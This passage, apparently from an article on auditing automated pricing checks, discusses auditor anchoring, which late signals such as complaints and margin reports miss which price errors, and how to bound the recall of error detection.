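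Each set of labels confirmed only a few unflagged items, but those few make a large difference to the first version's recall. The middle figure is a rough calculation from the sample.

| Labels | Unflagged items confirmed | Estimated recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the system's decision | 1 | 78% |
| With the system's decision | 4 | about 50% |
| Without the decision, with the author's corrections | 7 | 35% |

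Even if anchoring caused only part of the shift, a firm has good reason to hide the system's decision from its auditors. An auditor who knows that a price passed every test may check it less carefully and so undercount the errors the tests missed. Mixing flagged and unflagged prices in random order keeps auditors from inferring the decision, at no extra cost.

### Errors that come to light later

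Some missed errors become apparent later without an audit, through their effects on customers, sales or profit. The table shows which errors these effects tend not to reveal.

| Signal | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Overcharging that customers notice | Low prices, and high prices that make customers leave without buying |
| Refunds | A price that doesn't match what the customer received | Bargains, and overcharging that customers don't notice |
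| Sudden sales | A large price cut on a popular product | High prices, small errors and products few people look at |
| Margin reports | Low prices across a whole department | Wrong costs, lost sales and small losses in a large total |

Customers seldom complain about a price that is too low, and they may be slow to complain about one that is too high. If the cartridge sells once a day at $80 and one buyer in 50 complains, the first complaint will take about 50 days on average, by which time the retailer will have lost $3,400 in profit. Refunds can take just as long to reveal the error, and staff may record the reason only as "changed mind".

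A margin report can show a profit on a sale that lost money if the recorded cost is wrong. Suppose a pack of two cartridges costs the retailer $28, but the supplier's file gives the cost of one, $14. The software sets the price at $20, and the report shows a profit of $6 on each sale when the retailer is losing $8. Comparing the report with the supplier's invoices would reveal the error, but the invoices may arrive weeks later, and for download codes even a daily report comes too late.

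If staff correct flagged prices quickly, using customer complaints as the second detector makes the capture-recapture estimate of missed errors too high. Customers have the advantage of not relying on the firm's data, but they don't have time to complain about a price that staff have already corrected, so the overlap between flags and complaints is too small.

Late signals are more useful for setting an upper limit on recall. Suppose the tests catch 600 errors, and the retailer later finds 20 more through complaints and sales figures. Recall can't be higher than 600 out of 620, or 97%. An audit of 3,000 prices that found no errors would set a lower limit of 38%. If the retailer assumed it had missed only those 20, it would report 97%, though recall could be as low as 38%.
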